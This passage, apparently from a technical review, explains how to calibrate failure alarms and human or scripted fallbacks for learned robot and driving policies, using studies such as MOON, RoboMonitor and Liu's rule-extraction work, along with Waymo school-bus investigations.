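Separate calibration data can still come from conditions that differ from the test. *MOON* calibrated its alarm on new routes through the buildings used for training, then tested it in unseen buildings. The false-alarm rate was 13.0% instead of the intended 10% on one benchmark, and 8.0% instead of 7.5% on the other. Calibrating in a wider range of buildings would have matched the test better.

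When failures are too rare to calibrate on, one or two cases determine the threshold. To check for this, the designer can remove the lowest-scoring failure and see how far the threshold moves. If it moves far, the rule needs more data, or a stricter threshold until more are available.

The designer can also collect extra episodes where failures are most likely. In the warehouse, two failures in 60 narrow-passage episodes put the failure rate there between 0.9% and 11%. Twenty failures in 600 would narrow the range to between 2.2% and 5.1%. When calculating the overall failure rate, the designer must weight narrow passages by their 5% share of normal use, because the extra episodes overrepresent them.

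### A fallback that makes mistakes

Even when a rule triggers a request for help in time, the answer can be wrong. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a Texas case from the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo driverless car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

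An audit that counts only failures under the learner's control might miss this case. The remedy is to count failures during and after every request for help, and to test the fallback from the states in which it takes over. The fallback may fail much more often after a late takeover than in ordinary episodes.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested recovery from saved states in 66 failed runs of one policy. They called a state recoverable if the robot had at least an estimated 50% chance of finishing the task in the remaining time. In 14 runs, at least one saved state was recoverable by letting the policy continue. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, released any object it was holding and moved its arm back, raised this to 34. In the other 32 runs, neither option reached the 50% threshold from any saved state. In some other conditions, the scripted recovery made success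 less likely.

Takeovers can also spoil episodes that would have gone well. Shen and colleagues give a simple test for whether help is worthwhile overall. Let b be the policy's success rate alone, r the fraction of its successes that survive supervision, and s the fraction of its failures that supervision rescues. The supervised success rate is

br + (1 − b)s

In their experiment, b was 57.5%, r was 90.4% and s was 43.5%, which gives a success rate of 70.5% under supervision. If a policy that succeeds 95% of the time had the same r and s, supervision would lower its success rate to about 88%. For supervision to help a better policy, takeovers must spoil a smaller share of its successes.

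The balance between rescued and broken episodes also depends on which episodes trigger the alarm. On one benchmark, *MOON*'s recovery method rescued 43.7% of the interrupted episodes that would have failed but broke 44.7% of those that would have succeeded. It still helped overall because most alarms occurred in failing episodes. The alarm also missed 43.7% of all failures, which no improvement to the recovery method could rescue.

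A designer can also deliberately make the fallback worse and repeat the test. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) did this for reinforcement-learning methods that consult an existing controller during training. It compared the methods when the controller was badly tuned, its actions were biased or its observations were noisy. Some methods that had relied on the controller during training collapsed when it was badly tuned in later use. Similar tests for a human fallback could include slow responses, missing information and wrong answers.

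### A rule that never lets the learner act

A very strict threshold can make failures rare by leaving all the decisions to the fallback. Liu's September 2026 study gives an example. He turned the behaviour of trained agents into simple rules, each linking a type of state to an action. The combined policy followed these rules where it had them and used a fallback elsewhere, so the rules took the learner's role.

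Liu accepted a rule only if the agent had chosen the same action in a large enough fraction of its visits to that type of state. With a threshold of 0.90, so few rules qualified that the combined policy sent every held-out decision to the fallback, so its results were the same as the fallback's. With a threshold of 0.70 and at least eight observations per rule, the rules covered 98.3% of decisions in the pole-balancing task. Liu tried only these two settings, on small control tasks, so the study does not show at which settings coverage begins to collapse.

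A learner's share close to zero is the sign of this fault, and a report that gives only the failure rate would not show it. Possible remedies are to raise the limit on doubt, lower the required confidence, find a score that ranks cases better or collect more calibration data. Any looser threshold then has to pass the acceptance test again.

Giving the learner more control does not always improve performance. At the 0.70 threshold, Liu's combined policy averaged 206 on pole balancing, while the fallback, which averaged the outputs of eight trained networks, scored the maximum of 500 on its own. A designer should prefer the fallback here unless using it takes too many resources.

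### Evidence from real robots and cars

*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 40 trials of a monitored robot that packed reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, a miss rate of 17% (95% interval about 6% to 39%). The robot recovered from 13 of those 15, and no false alarm triggered a recovery. It completed 35 trials, so the system failed in 12.5% of them overall (95% interval about 5% to 26%). Automatic recovery can therefore work on a real robot, but these estimates are far too imprecise to support a limit of 1%.

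The urban track test by Jäger and colleagues measured both interventions and violations, but three runs without a violation show only that the failure rate is below 63%, at 95% confidence. None of these field results gives both a useful upper bound on the failure rate and the learner's share, so they cannot show how well chance-constrained rules work in practice.

Driverless cars cover far more distance, but the public figures can be hard to interpret. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin. Waymo said its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters each week across the United States. The violations come from one city and the encounters from the whole country, so dividing one by the other would not give a failure rate.

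Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to address the problem, but at least four more violations had occurred in Austin by the time of the CBS report. In November 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported a new federal investigation into whether the 2025 software recall had worked. To determine this, investigators need the number of school-bus encounters before and after the change, as well as the number of violations.
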